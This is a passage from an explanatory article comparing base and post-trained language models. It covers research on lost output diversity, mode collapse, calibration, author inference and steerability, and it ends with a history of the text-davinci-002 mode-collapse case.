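| Logical disagreement | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The first measure counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens and adjusts for length. The third, the Vendi Score, turns the same distances in meaning into a count. It is 1 if all 16 outputs are identical, 16 if all are unrelated, and 2 for the two groups of eight. The last uses a classifier to test whether sentences from two outputs imply or contradict each other. A score of 0 means each implies the other, 1 is neutral, and anything higher means contradictions outweigh implications.

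The tuned models' stories use more varied phrasing, and their events still contradict one another, but they are much more alike in subject and style. The jump from 0.23 to 0.80 probably exaggerates the gain in phrasing, because base models at low temperatures tend to fall into loops, and repetition within one story lowers the count. Someone who measured only the wording would still conclude that tuning had made the model more diverse.

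### When narrowing removes mistakes

Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. If a base model answers a question correctly half the time and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails, training it to be right every time must make its outputs more alike.

To separate the removal of errors from narrowing among good answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated $D$ on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 outputs and once for only the correct ones. If tuning only removed errors, $D$ for the correct outputs would not change. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83 per cent of the drop remained among correct outputs. The figure was 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval, another coding test. A single figure for lost diversity therefore combines a benefit,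 fewer errors, with a drawback, less variety among correct answers, in proportions that depend on the task.

Even where accuracy rises, narrowing can reduce the benefit of voting, a common way to improve a model's answers by sampling many and taking the most frequent. On GSM8K, voting added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's. Think had less to gain because it was already at 93 per cent, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the misconception was often the most frequent answer.

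Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out a chain of reasoning caused the loss of diversity. They made the Think models answer directly and reported that diversity didn't recover on any task. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summarisation. With reasoning suppressed, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on one summarisation set, close to the base model's 0.35, and roughly doubled on the other two. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added variety may come from mistakes. Even so, the claim that the collapse lies entirely in the weights is too strong.

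### Predicting text and acting

Li, Shi and colleagues had offered an explanation for this kind of narrowing two years earlier, in *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024). They first found that tuned versions of Llama 2 and the first OLMo were worse at next-token prediction than their base models on web pages, scientific papers, news and even the kind of chat data used in tuning. Further training on each type of text didn't close the gap.

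On their own outputs, however, the tuned models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. To see why, Li and colleagues drew 100 outputs for each of 80 prompts, adjusting the sampling so that short phrases were similarly varied in base and tuned outputs. The most common ten-word sequence for a prompt still appeared in 60 per cent of the tuned model's outputs. When the prompt asked how Python differs from JavaScript, the tuned model's outputs often shared the same long passages in the same order, with varied text in between.

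Li and colleagues call these passages *anchor spans* and suggest that they work like an outline. A long answer holds together more easily if the model can rely on what it will write later, but a good predictor of arbitrary documents has to keep its probabilities spread over everything that might follow. Li and colleagues think this trade-off is probably unavoidable for any model that acts towards goals. They have good evidence that the models they tested became worse at prediction, but the claim that this is inevitable is a conjecture.

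### Random numbers, games and poems

Randomness is a simpler test because the correct distribution is known. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. The tuned models were at least about ten times further from it, and Meta's tuned version produced 7 more often than all other numbers combined. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but by a smaller margin.

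Asking for ten numbers at once seemed to help. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did. They did this by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random. Most often their sequences had no repeats, which would happen by chance about once in 650 tries. The base model's sequences typically had three repeats, the same as a real random number generator's.

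Being this predictable loses points in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors, and a version of hide-and-seek with several hiding places, against a program that could read the probability of each move and respond to the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
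|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model is also exploitable, but much less so. SFT accounts for about a third of Tülu 3's decline in rock-paper-scissors and more than half of its decline in hide-and-seek.

The evidence on creativity is thinner. People compared four-line poems by the base model and two tuned models on four everyday topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on every topic, but never the one judged most pleasant. Raters' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who supply preference data judge the same way, preference training will favour pleasant poems over original ones. The comparison used only 15 poems per topic, so this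 evidence is only suggestive.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that a language model's replies are usually not random draws from a population, although people who use models to simulate survey respondents usually treat them that way. Told to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the percentages were swapped, it switched to B, so the instruction only changed which single answer it gave. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it said 42 in 78 per cent of calls. Told not to pick 42, it said 37 in 52 per cent.

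Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. On some of these tasks, the log probabilities of the top two answers differed by 14. A 70/30 split needs a difference of $\log(70/30) \approx 0.85$. Temperature divides the difference by $T$, so $T$ would have to be about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

The same model could write the distribution down almost perfectly, but the prompt had already given the percentages, so copying them would have been enough. A better test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues measured error by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. The error was 0.22 when they asked the model once for the spread of opinion, and 0.46 when they gave it 100 different personas and counted the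 answers.

In a comparison of base and tuned models on five artificial distributions, tuning raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF, which is another sign that preference training isn't required. In OLMo 2, the error grew at each stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. Not all further training increases the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, scored 0.17, slightly better than its base. The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three did badly on both five-option distributions.

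Training aimed directly at the problem can reduce it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 68 per cent. They then trained it with a reward that is higher for answers that appear too rarely in a batch and lower for those that appear too often. The probability of heads fell to 4 per cent, still eight times the correct value. Across their tests, the best method without training removed only 19 per cent of the error.

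### Was the narrowing already in the base model?

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that tuning mostly reveals preferences that a model acquired in pre-training. Their main evidence comes from metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Base on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors about other subjects, which taught the format ("X is a Y") without suggesting any answers. When asked for 100 metaphors on each of the five subjects, the model most often called time a river, doubt a shadow and language a map. On average, the most common metaphor for a subject already made up 39 per cent of the answers.

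Next, they added a single metaphor for each subject to the training data and measured how often the model used it. The model's existing favourite image rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of the answers when added this way, while its sixth most common image reached only 1 to 12 per cent. The model didn't adopt metaphors about food, which it had never produced before, and still wrote about rivers after being trained on one that compared time to a sandwich.

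Finally, they changed the prompt without training the base models further. With a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), the outputs were varied and messy. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama 3.1 produced a river in 87 per cent of outputs, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 produced a thief in 85 and 76 per cent. Outputs for most of the other subjects narrowed less. The most common image for nostalgia, for example, appeared in 16 to 31 per cent of outputs.

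The short phrase is evidence about the kind of document, as "Q:" and "A:" were for the question about France. A base model's variety then has two parts. With $d$ again for the kind of document, the entropy of the outputs splits into

$$H(y \mid x) = I(y; d \mid x) + H(y \mid d, x)$$

The first term is the variety that comes from not knowing the kind of document, and the second is the variety that remains once the kind is known. An assistant's cheerful opening and SFT on chat transcripts both remove much of the first term. If the second term was already small for assistant-like text, a model can lose most of its measured diversity without acquiring any new preferences. Some of Olmo 3's 62 per cent loss at SFT may be of this kind, since Karouzos and colleagues prompted the base model in only one way for each task.

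Two other studies support Fortier and colleagues' account. Parikh examined the probabilities base models gave to the 105-model panel's top answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. SFT didn't raise that share, though in the largest model it put more probability on the favourite. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) tried 100 openings on base models for tasks such as picking a random number. For many tasks, one opening produced nearly the same distribution as the model had after SFT. However, a fairly close match is easier to find among 100 openings, and none produced one for open-ended tasks such as naming a colour.

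Fortier and colleagues' own results contradict their further claim that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor five to seven times in the training data, the model adopted it. Five to seven repetitions is tiny next to the millions of examples in commercial SFT sets, many of them written by the same few models. The favourite metaphor for language also changed, from a bridge in the prompted base model to a map after fine-tuning. The base model's favourites depended on the examples in its prompt. It described time as a river 82 per cent of the time when the prompt contained three well-known metaphors, but only 27 per cent when it contained three less conventional ones.

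Other tendencies do seem to appear with tuning. When prompted to "pick a word", Parikh's 105 models produced "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. OLMo 3.1 32B's base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models on picking numbers. The base models already tended to avoid the lowest and highest numbers in a range, and tuning strengthened that tendency. Only the tuned models avoided round numbers, and a tuned model's most common pick couldn't be predicted from its base model.

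How much outputs narrow also varies between models with the same pre-training. Parikh scored models by how surprising their answers were given the rest of the panel's answers. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2, which share a pre-training run, differed by 1.6 bits, so V3.2's answers were on average about a third as likely under the panel's distribution. Most of that gap came from V3.2 sampling more widely, and it shrank when both models gave their most likely answer.

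Pre-training therefore seems to supply many of the favourites, while post-training affects which of them dominate, by how much, and whether new ones appear. Karouzos and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Think and Instruct took different paths on different data but finished within four points of each other. Neither study establishes how much each factor contributes. Fortier and colleagues tested five subjects on models of about 8 billion parameters and ran their fine-tuning experiments on only one of them, and their results may partly reflect assistant text in Qwen3's pre-training data. Karouzos and colleagues didn't vary the SFT data alone. A more direct test would be to prompt one base model in several ways, then train separate copies of it on narrow and broad SFT data.

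### Tuned models with more variety

A tuned model's outputs can also be more varied than people's. Skobelev and colleagues, who used more SFT to bring tuned models closer to human survey answers, ran a similar experiment on programming problems. They divided the similarity between two of a model's solutions by the similarity between two accepted human solutions. Before the extra training, this ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across four tuned models, so at least one model wrote programs that were less alike than people's. More SFT on human solutions moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. Some of the excess variety may have come from faulty code, since the human programs had all passed.

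Counting only good outputs can also reverse the comparison with base models. Fortier and colleagues cite a study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models could produce more diverse outputs than both base and SFT models once quality was taken into account. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, only four of which are readable, each with a different plot, while a tuned model writes 16 readable stories that share six plots. The base model's stories differ more on average, but the tuned model produces six different readable stories instead of four.

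## Why using tuned models gives poor intuition for base models

Regular ChatGPT users learn that a badly typed question usually gets the same answer as a tidy one. A base model continues the whole text it receives, including the mistakes, so a careless prompt makes a careless continuation more likely. Everyday use of tuned models hides this and several other differences, and prompting a tuned model cleverly doesn't always restore the base model's behaviour.

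### From evidence to request

Anything in a base model's prompt, such as the spelling, a date or a change of tone, can shift the weights $p(d \mid \text{prompt})$ on different kinds of document $d$. With a tuned model, the chat template mostly determines the kind of document before the user types anything, so the user's message mainly specifies a task.

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of code-writing models at filling a gap between two passages of code. Given the same surrounding code, most of the tuned versions did worse than their bases. When the code also contained written guidance about what it should do, the tuned versions generally did better.

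The most detailed descriptions of a strong base model are of GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI let very few people use. Janus, who wrote "Simulators", had access and published some impressions in 2023. Janus found the model far more sensitive to small flaws in a prompt than code-davinci-002, the base model of GPT-3.5. The older model tended to continue past a contradiction, often by making the story surreal. GPT-4's base model often failed to continue normally, and several times it wrote a complaint about the gibberish it had been writing and then ended the document.

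Gwern suggested that a better predictor draws more conclusions from every detail of a prompt, including details the writer never intended, and that users of the tuned GPT-4 wouldn't notice this because rating and reward modelling largely remove individuality and make such cues irrelevant.

The formula for the optimum of preference training shows how that could happen. Suppose the reference model gives a careful answer with probability 0.6 after a tidy prompt and 0.2 after a sloppy one, and the reward model scores the careful answer 0.4 higher in both cases. At β = 0.1, the odds of a careful answer rise by a factor of $e^4 \approx 54.6$ for both prompts, and the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.93. A user would hardly notice the difference between the prompts, although the odds still differ by a factor of six, as they did before.

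Janus's account is an expert's impression, not an experiment. OpenAI had not given permission to publish the outputs, and janus had used the model in depth only twice. Janus also usually generated four 100-token continuations at a time and picked one to continue, so the quality of the texts depended partly on janus's choices.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) seems to point the other way. It reworded questions for Llama 2 and found the tuned chat version more sensitive to the wording than the base model. But it measured sensitivity as the variance between wordings as a share of the total variance. Tuning tends to shrink the variance within each wording, which raises that share even if rewording has no more effect than before. For example, if the variance between wordings stays at 1 while the variance within them falls from 4 to 1, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Rewording a question is also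 a much milder disturbance than a contradiction in the middle of a story.

### Guessing who wrote a text

A base model can infer who wrote the text in its prompt, an ability that users of base models call "truesight". Janus measured it by giving GPT-4's base model a comment that Gwern had posted on LessWrong, followed by the words "comment by". The model put about 92 per cent of its probability on Gwern's name. A less prolific writer's name got only 6 per cent after her own comment on the same post, but that was still about 1,100 times its probability after Gwern's comment. With davinci-002, a weaker base model, the ratio was about four.

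Gwern is easy to identify, with more than 11,000 comments on the site. Tuning hadn't removed the ability to recognise Gwern, since the tuned GPT-4 gave the right name in all ten of another reader's tries.

The blogger dynomight later gave ten tuned models a new, unpublished post and asked who wrote it. Kimi K2 and Claude 4.5 Opus were right, and five of the others said Scott Alexander. A reader then pasted the post into Llama 3.1 405B Base with "Author:" at the end, and the model wrote dynomight's name with several extra i's, a spelling once used in the blog's subscription form. This is suggestive, but there were only a few tries, and the base model got a document to complete while the tuned models got a question.

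Much larger tests exist for tuned models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 per cent of some 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML, a machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had ever been public. It named none of the reviewers whose names it had rated as unfamiliar, and 76 per cent of those it had rated as most familiar. The ability seems to depend on how much of a person's writing was in the pre-training data.

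The topic alone doesn't explain such results. Claude Opus 5.5 named an author for 12 per cent of 34 recent papers on language processing when it saw only keywords and was asked who works on the problem. The figure was 53 per cent with the title and abstract, and 76 per cent with the full text and a direct question about authorship.

These results show that tuning doesn't erase author inference. Desai and colleagues didn't compare the tuned models with their base models, so we can't tell whether tuning weakens author inference.

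Both kinds of model can fall back on stereotypes. Janus noticed that GPT-4's base model, when given little text, portrayed the writer as more typical than they really were, for instance in education and background. These errors mostly disappeared when the model had more text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models misjudged authors' ages on texts selected so that formal writing did not indicate an older author.

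*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on a simpler question, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It compared six base models with their tuned versions on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. It measured sensitivity with $d'$, which is 0 at chance and negative when a model ranks texts the wrong way round. Tuning lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average. With a drop of that size, a model that started at chance would rate the AI text as more AI-like than the human one in only about 40 per cent of pairs.

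Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated human from AI texts well in every model, base or tuned, so the networks still contained the information, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. In the two families with checkpoints from each stage, the change came during SFT.

Tuning doesn't always make answers worse in this way. Several base models were poor at judging the truth of negated statements, such as those saying a city is not in a certain country, even though Laubrock could read the truth from their activations. Tuning fixed their answers. Whether tuning helps or harms can depend on the training data. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to a base model's SFT data, the model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages.

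### What the probabilities mean

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as their probabilities suggest: of the answers it gives with 70 per cent probability, 70 per cent should be correct. The usual measure of failure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

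Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for the finding that tuning hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

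These early tests often used multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

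More than 650 calibration evaluations covered models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many tuned models were not well calibrated, and they were usually overconfident.

The reason is that the pre-training loss penalises overconfidence. Suppose that on many similar questions a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3, but the first answer is right just 60 per cent of the time. Its average loss is $-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 \approx 0.696$. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training is unlikely to leave such an easy improvement unmade, provided the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

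Successful RLHF training can make a model overconfident, because it rewards giving the likeliest answer every time. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's favourite is right 60 per cent of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that gives its favourite with probability $p$ earns $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$ on average, which is highest at $p = 1$. The KL penalty only partly offsets this. For a model that starts at a calibrated 0.6, the optimum at β = 0.1 is about 0.92, although the favourite is still right only 60 per cent of the time.

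Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning harms calibration. SFT keeps the pre-training loss, so it could in principle preserve calibration. In one family of models built on Mistral 7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found the SFT model better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. By contrast, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning did significant harm and RLHF afterwards added little. The SFT data may explain the difference, because the loss rewards calibration only on the examples the model is trained on. In the 2023 experiments, calibration suffered more with badly distributed synthetic data and with longer training.

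The claim that base models are calibrated is also too broad. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when writing out their reasoning on mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of the samples to match that accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLVR increased overconfidence on mathematics, but the models already had calibration errors above 0.3 before RLVR.

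Results also depend on which probability a researcher measures. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined the token that states the final decision. On one set of questions, even before reinforcement learning, that token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 97 per cent of sampled responses, whether the decision was right or wrong. Once a model has written an argument for an answer, the answer is easy to predict. The uncertainty is in which argument the model writes, which researchers can see only by sampling repeatedly.

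### Confident mistakes and the chat format

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers to which each model assigned a probability of at least 0.95. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and the tuned models between 560 and 2,061. Within each pair, the tuned model gave 10 to 35 times as many as the base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error was 0.018 before tuning and 0.262 after.

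Three tuned models also received the same plain prompts as the base models, to test how much of this came from the chat format. The table shows the number of confident mistakes.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the increase, but their counts support this only for Mistral, and barely. With a plain prompt instead of the template, 51 per cent of the increase remains for Mistral, 34 per cent for Qwen3 and 15 per cent for Llama 3. The template has this effect only because training gave it a meaning, but someone who prompts a tuned model like a base model will still see a good deal less overconfidence than someone who uses the template.

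Longer answers may add to the apparent increase, because the confidence score is a geometric mean over all the tokens in an answer. A bare name with probability 0.5 scores 0.5. If the same name appears in a 20-token sentence whose other tokens each have probability 0.99, the sentence scores about 0.96, even though the name's probability is still 0.5.

The confidence percentages that tuned models write can be more useful than their token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the written percentages are better calibrated.

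### Ranking samples by likelihood

Users of GPT-3's base models had a simple way to improve results: generate many continuations and keep the one with the highest probability. Gwern found that this helped a great deal and that it couldn't be reproduced with RLHF models. The optimum for preference training suggests why. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

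A base model's probability measures how well a continuation fits the text before it. A tuned model's probability combines what the reference model's probability measures with the reward divided by β, so ranking samples by it favours a stock phrase if the reward model does. When most of the samples are near copies, there may also be little to rank.

Gwern's remark is based on experience using the models, and the closest measurement is of agreement between samples. Huang and colleagues tested whether answers were more often correct when a model's samples agreed on them. Their score is 1 when agreement separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. Base models scored 0.78 and tuned models 0.51. Simply lowering each confidence can't fix this, because the answers stay in the same order. The temperature fix from 2022 worked on models whose probabilities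 still carried information about which answers were right.

### When prompting doesn't restore the range

A tuned model's narrow default would matter less if a prompt could always override it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested this by training models towards one side of a disagreement about values and then prompting them to take the other side.

Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as collectivism versus individualism. For each of the six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, which makes twelve runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept the topics of work and family out of the training questions.

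Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family. They also became less steerable. In the steerability test, the prompt described one side as a principle and told the model to answer by it, and a question counted as steerable only if the model followed both sides when asked. The models did this on most questions at first, but as training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction. A smaller β made this worse in both RLHF and DPO.

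A model might fail because it won't give the requested answer or because it can't tell which answer that is. To separate the two, Dierking and colleagues showed the models the same questions and asked which option expressed a given principle. Recognition fell almost in step with steerability, and only a small share of the failures came from models refusing to give an answer they had recognised.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama 3.1 models, whose recognition and steerability were both near zero, on recognition questions alone. After a small number of updates, both measures were above 90 per cent, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts were worded alike, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks, and they don't claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

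The quick recovery makes it unlikely that the models had lost concepts such as individualism. A model that has learned to pick the trained option whenever it sees such a question would also fail the recognition test. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the untrained option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training. In Laubrock's experiments, too, a network contained information that did not reach its answers. A reasonable prompt still fails, as it would if the concept were lost, and users may conclude that the model has no such perspective to offer.

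The experiment shows that when a prompt fails after training, the failure is weak evidence about what the model could do before that training. It doesn't measure the full difference between a base model and an assistant, because at least one of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already tuned, and commercial training rarely pushes one value as consistently as the experiment did.

Changing the form of the prompt sometimes helps when an instruction doesn't. Dynomight had some success improving tuned models' chess by telling them to repeat a text exactly before continuing it. This turns the text back into a document to continue.

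### Few people have used a base model

From 2020, developers could use GPT-3's base models through OpenAI's paid interface. OpenAI later added instruction-tuned versions, and it wasn't always clear which base model each one came from. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how a user matched several of them to their base models by their shared odd behaviour on rare tokens. ChatGPT, a tuned model released in November 2022, then gave millions of people their first experience of a language model.

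Code-davinci-002 was the strongest base model that ordinary developers could use until OpenAI withdrew it from general access in March 2023. GPT-4 came out the same month, but OpenAI gave access to its base model only selectively, for research. Gwern estimated that janus and perhaps two other people had direct access, and that a few more used it through them. Most of what the public knows about the GPT-4 base model therefore comes from a handful of enthusiasts. The weaker davinci-002 was easier to get. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) still used it, and found that it and the base version of Llama 3.1 were among the best at reproducing the stylistic range of human writing.

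Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have since ended the shortage of base models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *language models model us* recalled that it used to be hard to find a base model for testing author inference, but that Llama and Mixtral had made it fairly easy. By November 2026, Laubrock could choose base versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3, Apertus 1.5, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, some with checkpoints from every stage of tuning.

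The base models that are easiest to run are mostly small. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B run on modest hardware, while the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 needs far more. The weights of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol are closed, so outsiders can't examine the base models behind these assistants. Someone who tries an 8-billion-parameter base model after months with Fable 5.2 is comparing models that differ in size, age and training data as well as tuning, and could easily blame the lack of tuning for mistakes caused by the model's small size. The smaller model's pre-training data may also have contained assistant transcripts.

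## The text-davinci-002 case: a behaviour blamed on the wrong training method

On 8 November 2022, janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*, the post that popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. It was about text-davinci-002, a tuned model that OpenAI sold access to (not the similarly named base model davinci-002). On 19 November, janus announced that OpenAI hadn't trained this model with RLHF, and the title became *Mysteries of mode collapse*.

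### What janus observed

Janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. Given the question "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, davinci continued in many different ways, while text-davinci-002 kept writing the same short essay, which began by saying there was no single answer and ended by leaving the matter to the individual. Text-davinci-002 gave many of the essay's tokens probabilities above 99 per cent. It wrote almost the same essay when asked "Are AIs real?"

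The behaviour was less consistent than janus's screenshots suggested. A reader reran the bare question and found that the essay's first word had a probability of about 36 per cent, while plain answers such as "Yes, bugs are real" accounted for about half.

Asking for a random whole number between 0 and 100 gave a cleaner comparison. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, whereas text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. Changing the prompt changed text-davinci-002's most probable number, usually to 33 or 42, and that number's probability ranged from about 10 to 70 per cent. When the prompt attributed the number to a fair die, the highest face was the most probable. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did. Putting the same code inside a chat removed most of that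 evenness. Janus noticed that questions and instructions, the formats most likely to resemble the tuning data, most often caused collapse.

At first janus suspected that the model had memorised a tactful way to answer controversial questions. What changed janus's mind was a set of greentexts, clipped stories in a format from the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired to represent LaMDA, the Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine had called sentient. The lawyer almost always walked out after a few lines, even when janus restarted the story from a later point. The tuning data can't have contained many stories like this, so memorisation seemed a poor explanation.

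Janus also edited the essay about bugs partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. One edit inserted the claim that people who believe in bugs naively mistake shadows for substance. The next sentences took the new claim into account, but the essay still ended with exactly the same sentence as before. Most of the other edited versions ended similarly, though in one the model concluded that bugs were probably real. Janus called such endings *attractors*, outcomes the text returns to after a disturbance, and had found nothing like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

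### The temperature test

Several people suggested to janus that tuning had merely lowered the model's effective temperature. If so, raising the sampling temperature should restore the variety. At 1.4, the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9, they soon became incoherent, but they still followed the usual essay up to the first nonsensical token.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose one token has a probability of 99 per cent, nine sensible alternatives share almost all of the rest, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share 0.001 per cent.

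| Next token | T = 1 | T = 1.4 | T = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 99.0% | 92.9% | 60.7% |
| Nine sensible alternatives | 1.0% | 6.5% | 15.3% |
| 50,000 unsuitable tokens | 0.001% | 0.6% | 24.0% |

At a temperature of 1.9, the favourite is still four times as likely as all the sensible alternatives together, but the unsuitable tokens are so numerous that they are now collectively more likely than those alternatives. If every position had this distribution, a ten-token passage would contain at least one unsuitable token about 94 per cent of the time. The sensible alternatives do not dominate at any temperature.

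The test also rules out the simple version of the temperature explanation. Suppose text-davinci-002 were just its base model at some lower temperature $\tau$. Sampling it at temperature $T$ would then give

$$\bigl(p_{\text{base}}^{\,1/\tau}\bigr)^{1/T} = p_{\text{base}}^{\,1/(\tau T)}$$

before rescaling, which is the base model at temperature $\tau T$. With $T = 1.9$, if $\tau T$ is 1 or less, the text should be at least as orderly as the base model's normal output, so there should be no word salad. If $\tau T$ is above 1, the text should be more varied than the base model's normal output, so the stock essay should be gone. Janus saw the essay and the word salad at the same setting, and no value of $\tau$ produces both. This was only one question and a handful of samples, but the random numbers point the same way. Changing the temperature can't move 97 ahead of 42.

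Janus also considered a repair that cut the probability of any token that seemed too likely. This fails because some tokens should have a probability near 100 per cent, such as the second half of a word the model has already begun. Undoing the collapse would require knowing which confident predictions were justified.

### What OpenAI had actually done

Commenters on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus's announcement of the error, soon found the real method in OpenAI's model index. OpenAI called it FeedME ("feedback made easy"). It was SFT on demonstrations written by people and on outputs of OpenAI's models that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, written by the data-labelling company Scale when text-davinci-003 came out, draws the same contrast between the two tuned models.

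| Model | Kind | Training after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 base model | none |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 base model | none |
| text-davinci-002 | tuned | SFT on demonstrations and top-rated outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | tuned | RLHF |

The table shows a second problem with the original comparison. Text-davinci-002 was probably built on code-davinci-002, so comparing it with davinci mixed the effects of tuning with those of a different pre-training run. Janus noted this in a footnote, adding that the two base models' random-number predictions were usually very similar. The choice of base model therefore probably matters little for the numbers, but the footnote doesn't show whether the same is true for the essays or the stories.

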